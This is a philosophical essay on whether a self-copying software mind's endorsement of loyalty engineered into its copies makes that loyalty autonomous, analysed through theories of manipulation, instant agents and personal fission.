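# Whether an Original Mind's Choice to Make Loyal Copies Counts Toward the Copies' Own Autonomy

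## The question and the ideas it rests on

In the philosophy of action, autonomy is self-government, which means acting on values that are in some relevant sense one's own. Human beings acquire their values over a single life, so the person who makes a choice is also the person who lives with the results. A mind that could copy itself would break that link. Suppose that, after careful thought, such a mind approves of making its copies loyal to itself or to a cause or employer it has chosen. Each copy will remember giving that approval, although no copy existed at the time. Does the approval belong to the copy's own past, and does it make the copy's loyalty autonomous?

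Suppose a mind that runs as software has spent ten years cataloguing recordings of endangered languages for an archive, and the recordings arrive faster than it can work through them. On Monday it thinks the matter over and decides to copy itself. On Tuesday it goes back to the recordings, and a second mind, the copy, wakes up. The copy remembers the ten years and the decision, and finds that it is devoted to the archive. It would naturally say that it had volunteered, although it did not exist on Monday, when the original made the decision.

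The original is the mind that decides to copy itself and carries on afterwards. The copy is the new mind, which starts with the original's memories, values and abilities, with or without changes. The endorsement is the original's considered approval, before the copying, of the copy's existence and loyalty.

A good deal turns on where the loyalty came from. In the case as told, the original already loved the archive and the copy inherits that love unchanged: this is carried-over loyalty. Now alter the case. The original cares about languages but feels nothing for the foundation that pays for the machines, and to keep the foundation happy it asks engineers to write devotion to the foundation into the copy. That is added loyalty. The copy has an attachment that the original never had, and it can remember not having it. If the engineers also arrange things so that the copy cannot give up this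 devotion, whatever it later learns or concludes, the loyalty is locked. (A carried-over devotion may be hard to shake too, but then the original was under the same difficulty and nobody created it for the copy.)

### Three questions in one

Three questions need separate answers before we can conclude that a copy's loyalty is its own from the fact that the original agreed and the copy remembers agreeing.

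The most familiar of the three questions is whether the original chose autonomously. It may have agreed under threat of deletion, on false information about the work, or because its makers had trained it never to refuse. Whatever test applies to a person who signs a contract or joins a religious order applies here too.

The question is whether the original's choice belongs to what might be called the copy's autonomy history, the past events that count for or against a mind's present values being its own. Memory alone cannot settle what belongs in that history. A technician could give a mind memories of a decision that nobody made, and no one would count that decision in the mind's favour. The copy's memory is better than that because it derives from a decision somebody did make, but whether that is enough remains open. It is also not obvious that the copy must be the same agent as the original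 for the choice to count. Sebo, in *time slice agency and moral responsibility* (2015), argues from ordinary practice, including the way people hold members of a group responsible, that an agent can be morally responsible for an action it did not perform.

Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, builds on the philosopher Alfred Mele's distinction between developing an attitude autonomously, possessing it autonomously over some period, and being autonomous with regard to its influence on what one does. Someone may develop a devotion autonomously and afterwards have no control over whether she keeps it, so a good history may not be enough for autonomy now. This matters for locked loyalty because even if the original's endorsement were faultless and fully credited to the copy, the copy would still be unable to change its mind.

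Whether the original chose freely is a separate question from whether its choice belongs to the copy. A choice made under duress gives little support to the copy's autonomy, even if the original's entire history counts as the copy's own. A completely free choice may also add nothing to the copy's autonomy if it belongs only to the original.

### Which influences undermine self-government

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the observation that outside influences explain everyone's values, so a theory of autonomy has to say when people's values deserve to count as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a similar difficulty, which is that philosophers agree on the standard threats to self-government, especially brainwashing and addiction, but disagree about what makes them threats.

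Nothing in the idea of autonomy limits it to humans. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, describes an autonomous agent, Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She can reflect rationally and act on her reflections, her value judgments are reasonably accurate and coherent, and she knows enough about her situation and options. Mogensen also stipulates that she has the right kind of past. He treats these conditions as jointly sufficient but does not claim that each is necessary, which is prudent because the condition about her past is the one philosophers dispute.

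Most of the theories that bear on the copy are procedural, meaning that autonomy depends on how an agent forms, reflects on or holds its values. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* explains that, on such a theory, any values are compatible with autonomy so long as the agent accepts them on its own, free of manipulation, coercion and the like. Loyalty therefore does not in itself disqualify a copy. Substantive theories, however, restrict what an autonomous agent can value. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, takes this view of artificial minds whose most basic desire is to serve, arguing that a being that always checks what someone else wants, and then wants that, hardly governs itself. If so, an original's endorsement could not make autonomous a copy whose deepest aim was obedience. This objection does not cover loyalties such as devotion to an archive,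 so the procedural question remains of how the copy acquired them or holds them.

Much of the literature concerns moral responsibility, roughly whether an agent is a fit target for praise, blame and resentment, and its conclusions may not carry over to autonomy. Fischer (2010), in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, describes responsibility and autonomy as the subjects of parallel literatures with similar analyses and strangely little contact. In his view, responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient, since autonomy also requires something like listening to one's own voice. If he is right, an argument that a manipulated agent is not responsible shows that she is not autonomous either, but an argument that she is responsible does not settle whether she is autonomous. Even the first inference is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person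 who cannot tell right from wrong might govern herself and still not be to blame for what she does.

### Frankfurt: the origin does not matter

Procedural theorists disagree about whether an agent's history affects its autonomy. Internalists hold that autonomy depends only on the agent's present psychology. In the best-known version of this view, Harry Frankfurt's, people have first-order desires, such as the desire for a drink, and can also have desires about those desires. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves them to act. When people are moved by the desire they want to be moved by, they identify with it and act freely.

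Frankfurt's own example is two drug addicts who will both take the drug whatever they think about it. One rejects the craving and the other is glad of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes the case, the willing addict acts freely in a way the unwilling addict does not, because he endorses the desire that moves him.

If a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, Frankfurt wrote in a passage that Mele (2025) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt also required that the person's desires and attitudes be fairly well integrated with the rest of his psychology. He was writing about responsibility, but others applied his account to autonomy, and Gerald Dworkin developed a very similar account of autonomy.

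If Frankfurt is right, the original's endorsement makes no difference to the autonomy of the archive's copy. That depends only on whether the copy, now awake, wholeheartedly endorses its loyalty, which it could do even if the original had never been consulted. Whether the original was free and whose choice it was would still interest a historian or a court, but would have no bearing on the copy's autonomy.

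The standard objection to Frankfurt is a regress. If a first-order desire counts as the agent's own only when a second-order desire backs it, then something must back the second-order desire too. Fischer compares appealing to a still higher level to standing the earth on a tortoise and the tortoise on another tortoise. The regress matters here because one possible answer to it is historical. Perhaps higher-order desires count as the agent's own only if the agent acquired them in the right way.

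### Psychological twins

Historical theorists, also called externalists, hold that an agent's autonomy or responsibility depends partly on how it came to have its values. Their best argument is a thought experiment about psychological twins, two agents with the same present psychology but very different pasts.

Talbert (2009) retells Mele's version in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* in order to resist it. Ann is a highly productive philosopher, and Beth's dean wishes Beth, a less productive one, were more like her. He hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth Ann's hierarchy of values. When Beth then reflects on her preferences, she finds that they all support a life of philosophical work, and she embraces that life without reservation. She meets Frankfurt's conditions as fully as Ann does. But the dean imposed Beth's values, while Ann developed hers herself, and Mele calls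 what Beth has left "ersatz self-government".

The logic is simple. If Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, and nothing in their present minds distinguishes them, the difference has to lie outside their present minds. Their pasts are the obvious place to look. A common diagnosis is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth: they gave her values by a route that did not pass through her own capacity to assess and control what she values. (Mele and Christman each work this out in detailed conditions, and for Mele it matters a great deal whether Beth can shed the new values.)

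Weimer observes that internalists have two ways to respond. One is to look for a hidden difference between the twins. David Shoemaker suggests that implanted attitudes are not open to critical self-reflection, so the victim has lost a capacity that her twin keeps. Weimer answers that a competent manipulator need not remove this capacity. The manipulator can make the new values so central to the victim's identity that she judges everything else by them, which is more or less what happens to Beth.

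The other way out is to deny that the twins differ in anything that matters. Talbert takes this view of blame, arguing that Beth's new values inform her judgments and explain her actions, as anyone's values do. If her new zeal led her to injure Ann deliberately to spoil Ann's research, telling Ann that Beth is beyond blame would be asking her to treat the injury as though a wild animal had mauled her. Anyone who says that Beth is not responsible the morning after her values change must also say whether she will be responsible in ten years and, if so, what will have changed. In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) adds that every human being began with a psychological profile she had no control over, so anyone who thinks that people become free must allow that an agent can act freely from a character she did not choose. The argument has force, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy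 points out, likening Beth to ordinary people might instead show that ordinary people are not responsible either.

More recent internalists have tried to define ownership without mentioning the past. Matheson's *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility* proposes that a desire or value is the agent's own if and only if it belongs to a set of psychological states that cohere, or is partly based on such a set. Christman had already raised the obvious worry about such views, that a sufficiently thorough manipulator can make a whole life coherent. The dispute comes down to whether someone who knew everything about Beth's mind as it now is could still think that something is missing. Many philosophers do think so, and on their view the copy's endorsement could matter.

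### Why copying strains historical theories

Even so, historical theorists built their conditions for lives in which the same agent has both the history and the values. Everyone assumes that Beth is the same woman before and after her brainwashing. Mele's condition excuses an agent whose long-standing values manipulators have suddenly reversed, provided, among other things, that this was manipulation "to which he did not consent". This wording relies on the same assumption, because "he" refers both to the person who might have consented and to the person who wakes up changed.

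Whether a copy chose its added loyalty depends on when its history begins. If its history begins when it wakes, another mind built the loyalty into it. The copy never consented, but it never refused either, and it had no earlier values to overturn. If its history includes the original's ten years, the loyalty looks like something the copy arranged for itself, much as a person might ask a hypnotist to make her love exercise. The engineers did the same work in either case, and the copy feels the same devotion.

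Bales distinguishes minds that come into existence already wanting to serve from minds whose earlier desires somebody has overwritten, and his argument covers only the first kind. The copy with added loyalty resembles both. It has been devoted to the foundation for as long as it has existed, but it remembers ten years of indifference. It also differs from Beth, a kind woman in a story Cyr adapts from Mele. In Cyr's variant, manipulators give Beth the values of a killer but leave her memory intact, and she is surprised at what she now wants. The copy is not surprised, because it remembers deciding to have the loyalty added.

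Christman makes a remark that seems to support the view that the original's endorsement counts toward the copies' autonomy. He suggests that for any process that supposedly subverts autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to form in that way, and that it would be wrong to call her non-autonomous merely because her means are unconventional. But in his example, the person who wants the process is also the person who undergoes it.

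Mele, a historical theorist, asks whether a replica with a borrowed psychology and its source are two persons or, at the moment of replication, the same person in two places. He believes they are two, but allows that the matter is not clear-cut. Talbert thinks we can often set such puzzles aside. For example, we can decide whether to blame Beth, who has been brainwashed, for a theft she commits today without knowing whether she is the woman who existed before the brainwashing. He grants that this does matter to whether she must repay that woman's debts or keep her promises. The original mind's endorsement is more like the promise than the theft, because it is a past act whose weight for the copy depends on how the copy is related to whoever performed it.

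Two ideas from elsewhere in philosophy bear on the relation between an original mind and its copies. In branching, or fission, one mind continues as two or more later minds. This raises the question of which of them inherits what the earlier mind did. In a Ulysses contract, a person authorises others to hold her to her present choice even if she later rejects it.

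## A replica that has never acted before: Mele's one-minute agents

Mele has invented agents, called minutelings, who closely resemble the archive's copy. Technicians grow cloned human bodies and keep them unconscious for years, exercising their muscles every day. For each body, they put together the complete psychological profile of a real person, including pseudo-memories that match that person's memories. When they merge the profile with the body, a conscious being comes into existence that can live for at most a minute.

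Suppose a minuteling receives the profile of a normal adult who responds to reasons and is morally responsible for what she does. At the moment of the merger, he and she face exactly similar situations, each calling for an immediate decision about something morally significant. She is responsible for her decision, but Mele says he is agnostic about whether the minuteling is responsible for his. The puzzle is simpler because a minuteling lives for only a minute, which gives him time to decide but no time to review the values behind his decision.

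Part of the difficulty is whether the minuteling and the adult are the same person. If they are two persons, as Mele believes, the decision is the minuteling's first action, since Mele, like many philosophers, counts deciding as an action. If they are one person in two places, his first action took place in the adult's childhood, and he has as much of a past as anybody. Theories of personal identity differ on which description is right.

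A copy whose loyalty carried over from the original is more or less one of Mele's minutelings, except that it is likely to live longer. Added loyalty raises a further complication, because someone has edited the copy's profile.

### Agents without a past

In "Born Yesterday" (1999), an article about personal autonomy, David Zimmerman introduced the name "instant agents" for agents who have an adult's beliefs, values and abilities from the moment they come into existence, before they have done anything.

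Mele also imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic and has the power, which human beings lack, to shed any of her desires or values. He argues that if she can do so instantly, she may possess her values autonomously from her first moment. An agent who possesses her values autonomously, he adds, seems capable of being morally responsible for acting on them. This gives no reason to think that an instant agent who is responsible must also be autonomous.

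Mele has never been willing to say that Athena is possible. One reason for caution is Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of Davidson that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts, because it lacks the causal history that thoughts require. If he is right, Athena has no thoughts either when she first appears, and so cannot yet act.

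McKenna's *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012) describes a more ordinary instant agent. A god creates Suzie Instant as a psychologically healthy woman who seems to be thirty. She remembers a twelfth birthday and a pony from her father, and takes pride in the years of effort that shaped her values, although none of this happened. Unlike Athena, she has some values that she cannot simply drop. McKenna gives her these because he thinks most people are like that, and he offers the example that he cannot, right now, stop valuing his wife's welfare.

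The copy differs from Athena, Swampman and Suzie because a real past produced its psychology. This answers Davidson's worry, since Mele holds that the way a minuteling acquires its profile allows it to have genuine beliefs and values. The copy's memories are also better than Suzie's memory of a pony that never existed, because the ten years of cataloguing it remembers did happen. If the copy is proud of those years, the original earned that pride by doing the work.

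One of the copy's beliefs may still be false in a way that matters. McKenna considers whether Suzie's false beliefs about her past might excuse her, and adopts Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers's reply that we can consider an action that does not depend on them. The reply works for much of what the copy does. If it catalogues a recording because it loves the language, it does not matter who did the cataloguing last year. But suppose it sticks with a tedious batch because it thinks, "I volunteered for this." If the copy is a new person, it did not volunteer, so it is acting on a false belief about the choice that is supposed to make its loyalty its own.

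### Having the right past, and lacking the wrong one

Some historical theorists set a positive requirement, that an agent have a past of some kind, while others set only a negative one, that the agent lack a certain kind of past, such as one that includes brainwashing. Any positive requirement, in Mele's sense, implies that no possible agent is responsible for its first action, so Suzie, Athena and a minuteling who is a new person all fail it. They can all meet a negative requirement because they have no past at all.

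Mele stops at a negative requirement because he suspects that some instant agents might be responsible for what they do first. He points out that anyone who wants a positive requirement can easily get one by adding that the agent must already have acted at least once. This addition does very little. Under it, if the copy is a new person, it could not be responsible for its first decision on Tuesday morning but could be responsible for its second, and it is hard to see what important change happened in between.

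McKenna argues that the negative requirement depends on a more substantial positive one. He imagines two versions of Ann, the industrious philosopher. One worked for years to strengthen her devotion to philosophy against the pull of parties and romance. The other, Ann*, had two obsessive professors for parents and absorbed their values without thinking about them. Nobody manipulated either woman, so both meet the negative requirement. Brainwashers who replaced Ann*'s values would not take away anything she had worked for, but McKenna suggests they would take away her opportunity to shape her values for herself, which she had even though she never used it. If this is why manipulation matters, an agent needs a past that contained this opportunity, and Suzie Instant had no such past.

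Like Ann*, a copy that is a new person got its values from someone else and did no work to develop them. But Ann* had thirty years to rebel, whereas on Tuesday morning the copy has had no time. It might get the opportunity later, if its loyalty is not locked. McKenna finds the requirement of such an opportunity very appealing but sees a drawback, because it is unclear how many human beings have had a real opportunity to assess the values they act from.

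### Four clauses and a deleted recording

Mele supports his negative requirement, which he calls NFMR, with cases like One Bad Day. As Cyr recounts in his *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, Sally was a self-centred and somewhat cruel teenager who worked hard on her character and became one of the kindest people on earth. One night psychologists erase the values that make serious violence unthinkable for her and implant others. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, sees no good reason not to if she can get away with it, and kills him that afternoon. When she falls asleep, the psychologists undo their changes. Mele judges that Sally is not responsible for the killing, and most participants in some experiments with similar stories seem to agree.

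According to NFMR, an agent does not freely perform an action, and is not morally responsible for performing it, if four things are all true:

1. For years, until manipulators intervened, the agent's values ruled out even a desire to do that sort of thing.
2. The agent was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which the agent did not consent and for which the agent is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed those values and made the action attractive.
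4. Because of the transformation, one of two things holds. Either the agent can still do otherwise, but only thanks to implanted values that are radically unlike the erased ones, or the new values make doing otherwise impossible, in roughly the sense in which Martin Luther said he could do no other.

In the first version of the archive story, the copy with added loyalty does not even meet clause 1, because the original felt nothing for the foundation, and an indifferent mind can still come to want to please someone. NFMR requires a sharper conflict. Suppose the original spent its ten years becoming a mind that could not even want to destroy a recording, but still has engineers write devotion to the foundation into its copy. On Wednesday the foundation asks the copy to delete some recordings that embarrass a donor, and the copy gladly does so.

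Suppose first that the copy is a new person. Clause 1 is false because the copy has existed for one day and has never had values that ruled out the deletion. Clause 2 is false because nobody can be responsible for having had values she never had. Clause 3 is partly true because the copy did not consent to what the engineers did and is not responsible for it. But the engineers gave the copy its first values, so they had no earlier values to transform. Clause 4 is also false because it is about the effects of a transformation. Mele likewise remarks that an instant agent with the psychology of a small boy does not satisfy any of the four conditions.

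If the copy is the original, clauses 1 and 2 are true, because the ten years and the work of becoming a mind that protects recordings both belong to it. Clause 4 may also be true, although it is a little odd to call the values erased when the same person, working on another machine, still has them. Clause 3 is false because the person whose values changed had asked for the change.

NFMR therefore does not excuse the copy on either view of who it is. To apply all four clauses, we would have to switch between the two views, counting the original's ten years as the copy's own for clauses 1 and 2 and then treating the copy as a newcomer for clause 3. That would include the original's values in the copy's past but leave out the original's consent.

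The copy could have such a past if it is the original, and the original agreed only because its makers had threatened it or lied to it about the foundation. In that case it arguably did not consent in any sense that matters, and all four clauses could be true. So the quality of the original's choice affects whether NFMR applies, but only if that choice was the copy's own.

NFMR does not apply to carried-over loyalty, whoever the copy is, because no one has manipulated anything.

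### A manipulated child

NFMR gives a sufficient condition for not being responsible. The copy does not meet it, but this does not show that the copy is responsible for deleting the recordings, let alone that it is autonomous. An agent who does not meet the condition may lack responsibility for some other reason, as in an example Mele gives.

Mickey is a very nice little boy who does a playmate a kindness, and this is arguably the first action for which he is morally responsible. Mike is a rascal who would have been unkind in the same situation. While Mike sleeps, manipulators replace his values with ones that match Mickey's, and the next morning he is kind too. NFMR does not cover Mike because little children do not have long-standing values for which they are responsible. Mele is still strongly disinclined to hold Mike responsible for his kindness, because the manipulators implanted the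 values behind it without his consent, these values were very different from the ones they erased, and he had no chance of doing the good deed without the manipulation.

In a passage that Mele quotes, McKenna objects that it is "just dumb luck" what values children start with, so it cannot matter how they got them. Cyr argues similarly in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* that if a child was not responsible for the earlier changes in his character, it makes no difference to his luck whether he, somebody else or nobody brought them about.

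Mele replies by reversing the story. Nice little Mickey is given the rascal's values overnight and gleefully does something unkind. Most people would think it unfair to blame him. Mickey had learned a little from the consequences of his actions and had adjusted his behaviour, which gave him some control over his values, though not enough for moral responsibility. Cyr does not think so little control can matter that much. I find the reversed story persuasive about blame, but its persuasiveness depends on what Mickey was like before.

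Mele's reasons for excusing Mike only partly apply to the copy. If the copy is a new person, engineers did implant its devotion without its consent, and it would never have deleted the recordings without them. But it had no earlier character for them to erase. In this respect it is less like Mike than like the instant agent with Mickey's psychology, about whom Mele is again agnostic. His verdict on Sally does not carry over either, because somebody reversed her values, whereas a copy that is a new person was designed from the start. Cyr notes that Mele separates these two kinds of agent and argues that even if designed agents are responsible, it does not follow that Sally is.

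Perhaps NFMR is the wrong test. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a family of "bypassing views", on which Sally is excused partly because her new attitudes bypassed her capacities for control. If the copy is a new person, this test cannot single out the added loyalty, because the copy had no part in acquiring anything it woke up with, including its love of languages and its patience. The test counts against all the copy's values or, if there must be existing capacities to bypass, against none. If the copy is the same person as the original, the engineers did bypass its capacities for control, but it had used those same capacities in deciding to let them.

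A person can also be responsible for an action without governing himself when he does it. Both historical and non-historical theorists accept that people can be responsible for something because of an earlier choice. In McKenna's example, a man freely gets drunk, knowing he will drive home. He is responsible for driving even if by then he has no idea what he is doing and is hardly governing himself. If the copy is the original, Monday's decision might make it responsible for Wednesday's deletion in the same way, but that would not settle whether it governed itself on Wednesday.

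Autonomy and responsibility can also separate in the case of Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed. McKenna follows Nomy Arpaly in saying that the brainwashers violated Beth's autonomy by robbing her of a character she had made for herself, and he adds that she might still be responsible for what she does afterwards. A copy that is a new person has not suffered this wrong, because nobody took a character away from it, but that does not show that the copy governs itself.

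### Evidence from another mind's life

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold the best-known positive view, which Mele and McKenna both discuss. They argue that an agent is responsible for an action only if she owns the mechanism that produced it, such as practical deliberation or unreflective habit. She comes to own a mechanism by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world and as a fair target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and she must base both beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way.

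The copy plainly has both beliefs. It remembers ten years of choices and their results, including colleagues thanking it for some and complaining about others. Whether these memories count as its own evidence is less obvious. If the copy is the original, they do. If it is a new person, the memories are records of somebody else's life, but they are accurate records of a mind built exactly like its own. A person who learns how one clock in a batch keeps time has good evidence about the others. The copy likewise has good evidence that a mind like this one makes choices that have effects, and that people can fairly hold such a mind to account. Suzie Instant lacks such evidence because her memories don't record anything that happened.

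So the original's life can serve as evidence for the copy, if evidence is all that Fischer and Ravizza require. But Mele suggests that on their view an agent may also have to acquire these beliefs partly in response to the consequences of her own past actions, which would make taking responsibility a matter of history. A copy that is a new person could not meet that requirement before it had acted, however good its evidence.

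Mele doubts that this further demand is justified. He describes Phil, who has long believed on philosophical grounds that nobody can fairly be praised or blamed. Overnight, brain surgery gives Phil the opposite belief without drawing on any of his experience. He spends Saturday helping to build a house for charity, as he often does, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. Most readers would be reluctant to deny him credit merely because of how he got the belief. If they are right, the copy does not need a past of its own to see itself as responsible in the way that counts. Phil's case makes this conclusion easier to accept, though, because he was already generous and the surgery did not give him his reason for helping.

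Added loyalty raises a difficulty that carried-over loyalty does not. The original spent ten years acting out of love for the archive, so the copy knows what it is like to act from that love, including when it leads to overwork. But the original never acted out of devotion to the foundation, so the copy has no evidence, from its own life or the original's, about how it behaves under that devotion. On Wednesday it may be surprised by what it is willing to delete. How serious the difficulty is depends on how finely we divide up mechanisms. If the relevant mechanism is deliberation in general, the original had plenty of practice with it, and the new value is just one more input. If it is deliberation under the influence of this devotion, the copy will have to find out for itself how it works.

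Making a mechanism one's own, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, resembles autonomy but is narrower. A mind can accept that it is answerable for whatever its deliberation produces and still have a value that it would reject if it could. The original's endorsement also matters less on their view than one might expect, because the copy's picture of itself rests on a long record of acting and answering for those actions, and the original's approval on Monday is one entry in that record.

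### If the past is irrelevant, or only sometimes relevant

Internalists, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* classes as "current time-slice" theories, think the copy's past doesn't matter. They think it is enough that the copy sees itself as an agent and a fair target of blame, however it came to see itself that way.

McKenna gives internalists a good argument. He imagines that the god who made Suzie Instant also makes Suzie Normal, starting from a fertilised egg and leaving her to grow up in the ordinary way. At thirty she happens to be an exact psychological duplicate of Suzie Instant, and the two make the same choice in the same situation. If Suzie Normal is responsible, it looks arbitrary to excuse Suzie Instant merely because her causal history took an instant rather than thirty years. The argument is stronger still for a copy whose loyalty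 is carried over from an original, because the copy's character did develop over years, in the original. Yet McKenna stays officially agnostic, because he also finds it hard to believe that Beth is free after the brainwashing.

He suggests, as one way to explain away that intuition about Beth, that Ann is responsible for more than Beth is, because Ann is responsible for her values as well as for acting on them. An internalist could divide responsibility similarly between the original and the copy, which would give the endorsement a modest role. If the copy is a new person, the original is responsible for the copy's devotion to the foundation, and the copy is responsible for what it does out of that devotion.

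Vargas (2006) comes close to this in *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency*. He argues that people have good reason to care about certain capacities, including basic rationality and sensitivity to moral considerations, and that an agent who has them is responsible even if a manipulator supplied them. History matters when the capacities are missing, as with the drunk driver. He adds that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided, so the manipulator can be responsible too. On this view, the copy could be fully responsible for deleting the recordings while the original and the engineers also bore some responsibility. But Vargas claims that these capacities make an agent a suitable target for praise and blame, not that they make its values its own.

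Matheson wants to explain ownership without appealing to the past. He explains what makes a mind coherent by imagining an ideal narrator who knows all of an agent's present psychological states. An action is the agent's own if the narrator could tell an intelligible story about why it makes sense given who she is, how she believes she became that sort of person, and how the action fits her plans. Beth has to guess how she became who she is, and supposes that she had grown tired of her old life. The copy remembers asking for its devotion, so its story is more coherent than hers. But the endorsement helps only as a present memory. A copy with a planted memory of an endorsement that never happened would have an equally good story, so anyone who thinks this copy is worse off has to appeal to the past.

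Cyr agrees with internalists that an agent's history cannot by itself remove responsibility, but he thinks it can reduce it. His reason is constitutive luck, or luck in being the kind of person one is. People gradually reduce this luck by reflecting on and reshaping their values. Cyr argues that a manipulated agent like Beth is responsible for what she does, but less so than Ann, who had more control over becoming the person she is. If the copy is a new person, all its values are a matter of luck for it, including those carried over, and its responsibility starts low and can rise as it reflects. If it is the original, it keeps the benefit of its ten years of reflection. Mele, who thinks history matters to responsibility, tentatively suggests something similar, that an agent who has no responsibility for any part of her inner condition lacks "full-blown" responsibility for acting from it.

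On Haji's hybrid view, in words Mele quotes, responsibility "does not require that one have a past", but if one does have a past, it must be of a certain sort. This treats Suzie Instant and Beth differently, which matches many people's intuitions. The view also fits the copy well at first. If the copy is a new person, it has no past to disqualify it, and if it is the original, its past includes an endorsement that may make the engineers' work acceptable.

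Haji also distinguishes two stages of moral agency in human beings, one in childhood and a later one for the agents children become. This distinction is hard to apply to the copy, which wakes with an adult's psychology and either no childhood or somebody else's. McKenna notes that in earlier work Haji treated autonomy or authenticity as a condition on responsibility separate from freedom, and made the historical requirement part of that condition. On that account, we have to settle whether the copy's loyalty is its own before we can decide whether the copy is responsible, and we can't begin until we specify how much of the original's past the copy has.

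## A killer who divides in two: which past acts belong to a copy

Philosophers have mostly studied what a new mind inherits by asking about guilt, since few people think a murderer should escape punishment because of a metaphysical technicality. Pummer (2014) describes such a case in *Does Division Multiply Desert?* A man kills an innocent old woman because she cut in front of him at the grocery store. Within a week he has sincerely repented and started volunteering at a soup kitchen, and punishing him would benefit nobody. A drunk driver then hits him as he cycles home, destroying most of his body and separating the hemispheres of his brain. Surgeons transplant each hemisphere into its own cloned body, and either one alone would have been enough to continue his whole mental life. The next morning two men, whom Pummer calls Lefty and Righty, wake up in cottages a hundred miles apart, each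 remembering the murder.

In this case of fission, Lefty has the killer's left hemisphere and Righty has the right. Either one would have been the killer if only their hemisphere had survived, so Pummer calls both of them the killer's "continuers." They cannot both be the killer, because that would make them the same person, and tickling Lefty does not make Righty laugh, as it would if they were.

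### Twenty years or forty

Suppose the killer deserved twenty years in prison. Pummer shows that three attractive claims about what he and his continuers deserve cannot all be true:

- *Desert*: people who culpably do something very wrong ought, other things being equal, to be made worse off for it, even if they have repented and nobody gains.
- *Irrelevance of Others*: the mere existence of another person cannot affect how much punishment someone deserves.
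- *Irrelevance of Division*: the total amount of deserved punishment cannot grow merely because a person divides.

Desert implies that the killer deserves twenty years. If only Lefty had survived, he would be the killer and would deserve those twenty years. Irrelevance of Others implies that he still deserves them when Righty also survives, asleep in the other cottage. The same reasoning applies to Righty, so the two together deserve forty years, which contradicts Irrelevance of Division.

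If only the person who committed a crime can deserve punishment for it, and neither Lefty nor Righty is the killer, then neither deserves punishment. Pummer finds this hard to believe, because only "a technicality involving the logic of identity" prevents Lefty from being the killer. In Pummer's view, Lefty can deserve punishment for what the killer did because he is the killer's continuer.

Another option is to give each man ten years. Lefty would then deserve half as much punishment because Righty's operation happened to succeed, but Pummer argues that luck can change how much punishment people suffer without changing how much they deserve.

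The remaining option is to accept the forty years. Ten rounds of division would then produce 1,024 people and 20,480 years of deserved punishment for one murder. Pummer thinks a believer in desert could perhaps accept this, but finds a worse problem when people fuse. Angela deserves twenty years for a planned murder and Barbara fifteen for an impulsive one. If they merge, the resulting person plausibly deserves something in between. But if Angela first divides into a million people, who all merge with Barbara seconds later, the twenty-year sentences far outweigh the fifteen-year one, and the resulting person seems to deserve more even though nobody has done anything worse. Pummer concludes that we have some reason to rethink desert.

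The step about continuers is still useful to someone who rejects the idea of desert. If Pummer is right, an act can count against a person who did not, strictly speaking, perform it. So even if the archive's copy is a new person, it might inherit Monday's decision.

### An original that stays where it is

Lefty and Righty each have half of the old brain, so nothing favours one over the other. But when the archive's mind copies itself, one mind goes back to the recordings on Tuesday as though nothing had happened, and another wakes up for the first time. This is closer to a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Walker retells in *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011). A traveller steps into a scanner that normally destroys his body and builds a replica on Mars. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen, because a new model of the scanner builds the replica without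 destroying him.

Philosophers usually assume that it would be arbitrary to say the killer survives as Lefty rather than Righty, though *Must Objects Which Undergo Fission Cease to Exist?* disputes this. It is not arbitrary to pick out the traveller who walks out of the scanner as the original, because he has the same body and has not been interrupted.

The copy may also fail to be a continuer, meaning someone who would have been the original if the copying had destroyed the original. People who think psychology makes a person the same over time can count the copy as a continuer, but those who think the brain does will not, because none of the original's matter passes to the copy. Lefty and Righty, however, each received half a brain, which is enough for many physical theories. So someone could accept everything Pummer claims about Lefty and Righty and still think the copy is a new person.

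If the killer had copied himself instead of dividing, the man who committed the murder would still be around to serve his sentence, even if the copy went free.

For minds that run as software, the asymmetry may be superficial. Suppose technicians move the original to a new machine overnight and start the copy on the old one. A theory that identifies a mind by its hardware would then imply that the copy made Monday's decision. To avoid this, a defender of the theory would have to identify the mind by its running process instead, and explain why an uninterrupted process matters more than the pattern it carries.

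### Who decided on Monday?

| Theory | Who made the decision | Did the copy make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-branching psychological continuity | The original | No, though on Parfit's view the copy may have everything that matters |
| Overlapping persons | Two persons who shared one mind until Tuesday | Yes |
| Momentary stages | A stage linked to both later minds | Yes, in the sense in which the original did |
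| Types and tokens | A type of person that then had one instance | Yes as a type, no as an instance |
| Bodily continuity | The original | No |

According to the non-branching theory, the standard psychological one, a later person is the same as an earlier one if overlapping chains of memory, intention and character connect them and no rival is equally well connected to the earlier person. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, explains that philosophers added the clause about rivals to deal with fission. Taken strictly, the theory implies that the killer ceases to exist after dividing. If it also treated the copy as an equal rival, the archive's original would cease to exist on Tuesday because a copy woke up somewhere else. It is more sensible to count the original as the better candidate because it never stopped running. On that view, only the original made the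 decision.

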